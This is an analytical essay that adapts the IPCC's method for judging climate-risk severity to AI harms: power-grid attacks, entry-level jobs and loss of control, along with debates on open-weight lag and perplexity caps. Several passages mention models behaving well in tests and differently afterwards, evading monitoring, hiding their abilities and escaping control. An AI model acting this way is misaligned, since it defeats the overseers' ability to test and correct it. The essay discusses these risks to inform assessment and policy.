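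Developers train AI models partly by reinforcement learning, in which they set tasks and reward successful results. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training tasks contributed to recent incidents. These smaller failures show that training can go wrong in the way that worries people, but not how likely a later failure is to be beyond repair.

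Views on timing depend largely on how soon people expect AI to improve itself. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of better training methods, discovered partly by AI, could come as early as 2027. If each generation of models builds the next one faster, people may have little time to correct a mistake, so most of the response would have to come beforehand, through monitoring and containment. Lorica argues that progress in monitoring deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of a model's performance.

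The table gives a rough classification of the entries for the three harms.

| Criterion | Power grid | Entry-level jobs | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Empirical, once assessors choose between deaths, cost and days without power | Depends heavily on values: does a worse first job count if the country as a whole gets richer? | Depends heavily on values: what do people lose if machines decide well on their behalf? |
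| Likelihood | Empirical, with few past cases | Empirical, and new payroll data could settle much of it | Empirical in principle, with no past catastrophe |
| Timing | Empirical | Empirical, except for how to compare a slow harm with a sudden one | Empirical for the date, but values decide how much later generations count |
| Ability to respond | Mostly empirical | Partly a forecast of what voters will accept | Empirical beforehand, and fixed by definition after a permanent loss |

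The grid case is the most like a climate risk. The jobs case has the best data but the deepest disagreement about what counts as harm. Most people would agree that the worst outcome of losing control of AI would be terrible, and the dispute is mainly over whether it could happen.

### When an act is irreversible but the harm is not

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and modify it. A developer who publishes them cannot get them back. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no lab can then enforce a safeguard. Publication is therefore irreversible, though any harm that results may not be.

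| | People can repair the harm | The harm is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can withdraw the model | An online model gives thousands of people bad tax advice | An online model helps a poisoner before the company closes the account |
| Nobody can withdraw the model | Criminals use downloaded weights to cause a blackout, and crews restore the power | Terrorists use downloaded weights to make a virus that kills many people |

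AR6 applies irreversibility to consequences, so publishing a model's weights isn't severe just because nobody can undo it; publishing a poem is also permanent. The permanence of publication matters because it removes the option to act on what people learn later, which is the reason Arrow and Fisher gave for leaving the redwoods standing. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can still restrict it if testers find a dangerous ability next month. After publication, the company has lost that option, and society is less able to respond.

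The lost option may matter little, however, if a similar model is already free to download. An assessor should then count only the additional danger, as AR6's teams counted only the harm that climate change adds. Keeping weights private also means giving up some benefits. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a signal, using a model small enough to run on their phones. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders as well as criminals.

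### How much time there is to respond

The most capable models are usually closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. The delay before an open-weight model catches up roughly indicates how long defenders have before a new ability becomes available to everyone.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took open-weight models' scores on a general index and found the date when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. Epoch AI, a research group, made a similar comparison with its own index, and Mozilla compared the length of tasks that models could complete. Two other studies looked only at cyber abilities: Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

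| Source | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days for the best model, 177 for the best American one |
| Epoch AI | General, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cyber | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |

The cyber figures apply to the power grid. Suppose a utility needs 12 months to find and replace the equipment that a new kind of attack could disable, and starts on the day a closed model first shows it can carry out the attack. If open-weight models catch up 6 to 7 months later, the utility remains exposed for 5 to 6 months after anyone can download a model with that ability. The exposure grows to 8 months if they catch up in 4. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*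 reports AISI's warning that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

The lag can overstate the time available. Attackers may steal a closed model or bypass its safeguards, and a utility without access to that model may not learn of the danger for months. The lag can also understate the time, since Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A lag measured on an index is also weak evidence of the lag for any particular skill. Still, a range of 4 to 7 months is much more useful to a utility than describing its ability to respond as "limited".

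*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, is about what people could do with those months. They expect it to become harder to control who has a given ability, so they look for ways to reduce the harm once the ability has spread. They describe three kinds of measure, which are avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying its effects. For the grid, these might be prosecuting attackers, disconnecting control systems from the internet, and storing spare transformers. This is close to the IPCC's idea of adaptation, which also takes the hazard as given.

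The same measures work less well for the other two harms. Stockpiling does not help a graduate who needs a first job, and a remedy is no use after a permanent loss of control. The lag is also less informative for these harms, because an employer can replace beginners with a closed model as soon as it goes on sale, and the first system to escape control might well be one that its developer never released.

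### A finding in the IPCC's form

A finding about the grid could take the same conditional form as the IPCC's findings about severity:

An AI-assisted attack on a power grid is severe if it leaves at least 1 million people without electricity for a week or more. An attack would be this severe if a model can disable grid control equipment with little expert help (capability), if anyone can download that model and attackers can reach equipment at many utilities from the internet (deployment), and if those utilities take more than seven months to fix known flaws and cannot restore power by hand (safeguards).

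The evidence for the three conditions is uneven. GLM-5.3 can build attacks on ordinary software, but this does not show that it can disable a power grid. The tests do show that a capable model with weak safeguards is free to download. Each country's regulator could find out how quickly utilities repair flaws and whether they can operate manually. An assessment team would probably assign low confidence to the overall finding, although parts of it are well supported.

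The seven months come from the upper end of the measured lag, so a team would have to revise that figure as the lag changes. A reader who cares more about deaths could replace the first clause with "killing more than 50 people" and keep the rest. That version would need different evidence, because the number of deaths depends on the weather and on whether hospitals have generators. A utility can also see from the last condition what would make the finding false in its own case, which it could not do if the finding said only that cyberattacks are a "critical risk".

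The finding includes no probability that anyone will attack. AR6 allowed this for climate risks, but the omission is more serious here because an attack, unlike a storm, happens only if someone decides to carry it out.

### No Article 2 for AI

The IPCC identifies key risks to serve the objective in Article 2 of the climate convention, but no treaty gives AI assessors a comparable objective. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI commits its parties to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not specify a danger that they must jointly prevent. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, referred to "White House Accords" under which AI companies had agreed to establish safety standards. That agreement covers how companies should work and doesn't specify which harms matter most.

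Which AI risks count as key depends on the objective of the list. A finance ministry might want to know which harms would cost the most, while a security agency might want to know which ones an enemy could cause.

But Article 2 never settled much either, because governments left "dangerous" undefined, and the IPCC has still worked with the word for decades. An AI panel could state its own purpose, such as finding the harms that no country could prevent alone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, proposes a much narrower aim: to avoid AI systems building ever better AI systems without human oversight (unsupervised recursive self-improvement). That aim would suit an assessment of loss of control, but it would leave out the graduates.

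A purpose that a panel of experts wrote for itself would not have the consent of governments, so it would carry less weight than Article 2, which the parties to the climate convention accepted.

### A counterpart to warming

Climate scientists can relate coral loss, heat deaths and failed harvests to a single variable, the rise in global temperature. Independent groups measure it and publish their data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposes a measure that might serve a similar purpose for AI.

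Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. The text comes in small pieces called tokens, and the model gives a probability to each possible next one. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to 1 in 5, its perplexity falls to 5. Pachocki regards modern AI as mostly a way of harnessing the intelligence that comes from learning to predict well, so he expects perplexity to track the field's general progress. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a stated milestone.

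Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published his company's figures in December. But he saw three problems with using loss as a limit.

A model's loss reflects only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, not the later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the stronger model.

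A developer could also, with almost no effort, make its loss look worse without weakening the model. If the limit covered only the first stage, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their users' intentions.

Other critics have tried to measure the first problem. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Perplexity therefore barely changed during three years in which models improved rapidly. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight models of the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did. If the same is true of closed models, which Ivanov considers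 far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, so an advance that now takes a year would take about 23 months.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how easy perplexity is to cheat. A developer could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to every token containing a Z, and since −ln(0) is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite, although it might be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones could be hard to tell from ordinary design choices. Companies would also accumulate discoveries they could not use under the cap, and progress could be very fast if it were lifted.

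Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a cap, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think even an incomplete standard would gain time, and that companies could add to it later. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Expecting a single variable to track AI harms may be unrealistic, since warming alone rarely makes even a climate risk severe. But most climate hazards do increase with temperature. For AI, assessors would do better to choose a measure for each harm. For harm to the grid, they could use scores on cyber tests, and for harm to jobs, the share of tasks that employers automate. They could not then put all the harms on one diagram.

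### Scenarios, opponents and missing records

Climate modellers around the world use the same few scenarios of future emissions and social development, so IPCC authors can compare a study of crops with one of floods. AI researchers have no shared scenarios, so one may assume that progress stops at today's level while another assumes that AI soon does all AI research. Their estimates of job losses could then differ a hundredfold even if they agreed about economics.

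A modest start would be to define three levels each for capability, deployment and safeguards. AR6's teams defined their own levels of exposure and vulnerability, so an assessment of AI harms could proceed even if its common levels were imperfect. The Delphi study's two scenarios were already a step in this direction, though a brief one.

A harder problem is that people, and perhaps AI systems, can act strategically. Unlike a storm, a hacker looks for the weakest point in a defence. If utilities protect their control rooms, attackers may turn to the companies that supply the software, so past success is a poor guide to future safety. A model might also behave well during a test and differently afterwards, which is why Raman and colleagues made deception during evaluations one of their three case studies.

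Climate assessments already account for strategy to some extent, since emissions depend on what governments expect of one another. Security engineers routinely assume a capable attacker and ask what that attacker could do, without estimating how often one will appear. This approach fits the conditional form well, but it works less well for a model that hides its abilities, because the assessor may not know what to assume.

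Data on past frequencies are also scarce. The AI Incident Database holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, according to Grey and Segerie, but they treat these as individual and local harms. These cases can support estimates for biased hiring or car crashes, but extrapolating from them to a global catastrophe would be like using minor floods to predict the collapse of an ice sheet. The IPCC faces the same difficulty with ice sheets and relies on physical models, but nobody has an equally trustworthy model of how an AI system would escape control.

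### An IPCC for AI

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, Eric Schmidt and others proposed an International Panel on AI Safety, inspired by the IPCC, in which independent experts would regularly assess the state of AI and its risks. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel on AI now do parts of this work.

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues doubted that one body could combine scientific depth with the support of many governments. They recommended a UN-led assessment alongside an independent scientific one. The IPCC tries to achieve both scientific depth and government support, which is partly why governments approve its summaries line by line and why its reports take so long.

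Speed is the most obvious objection to copying it. Eight years separated the Working Group II volumes of AR5 and AR6. By Mozilla's estimate, the length of task that the best closed models can complete doubles about every 5.5 months. At that rate it grows by a factor of

2^(12 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 4.5

in a year, so even an annual report would be badly out of date before the next one appeared. The measured lag between closed and open-weight models is shorter than the time the IPCC needs to take a report through its successive drafts and reviews.

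Access to evidence is another difficulty. IPCC authors assess published research, but much of what matters about AI is known only inside a few companies. Kaplan acknowledges that labs rarely share figures such as their training loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. A panel could not count on every company to do the same, and would probably need a legal right to the data, which the IPCC has never needed.

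People's views on whether a week without electricity is severe will not change every 5.5 months, so a panel could consult widely on its definitions and keep them for several years. A small technical team could then update the evidence on capability, deployment and safeguards every few months. To publish that often, the team would have to skip the IPCC's long rounds of review. It would make more mistakes as a result, but could correct them in the next update.
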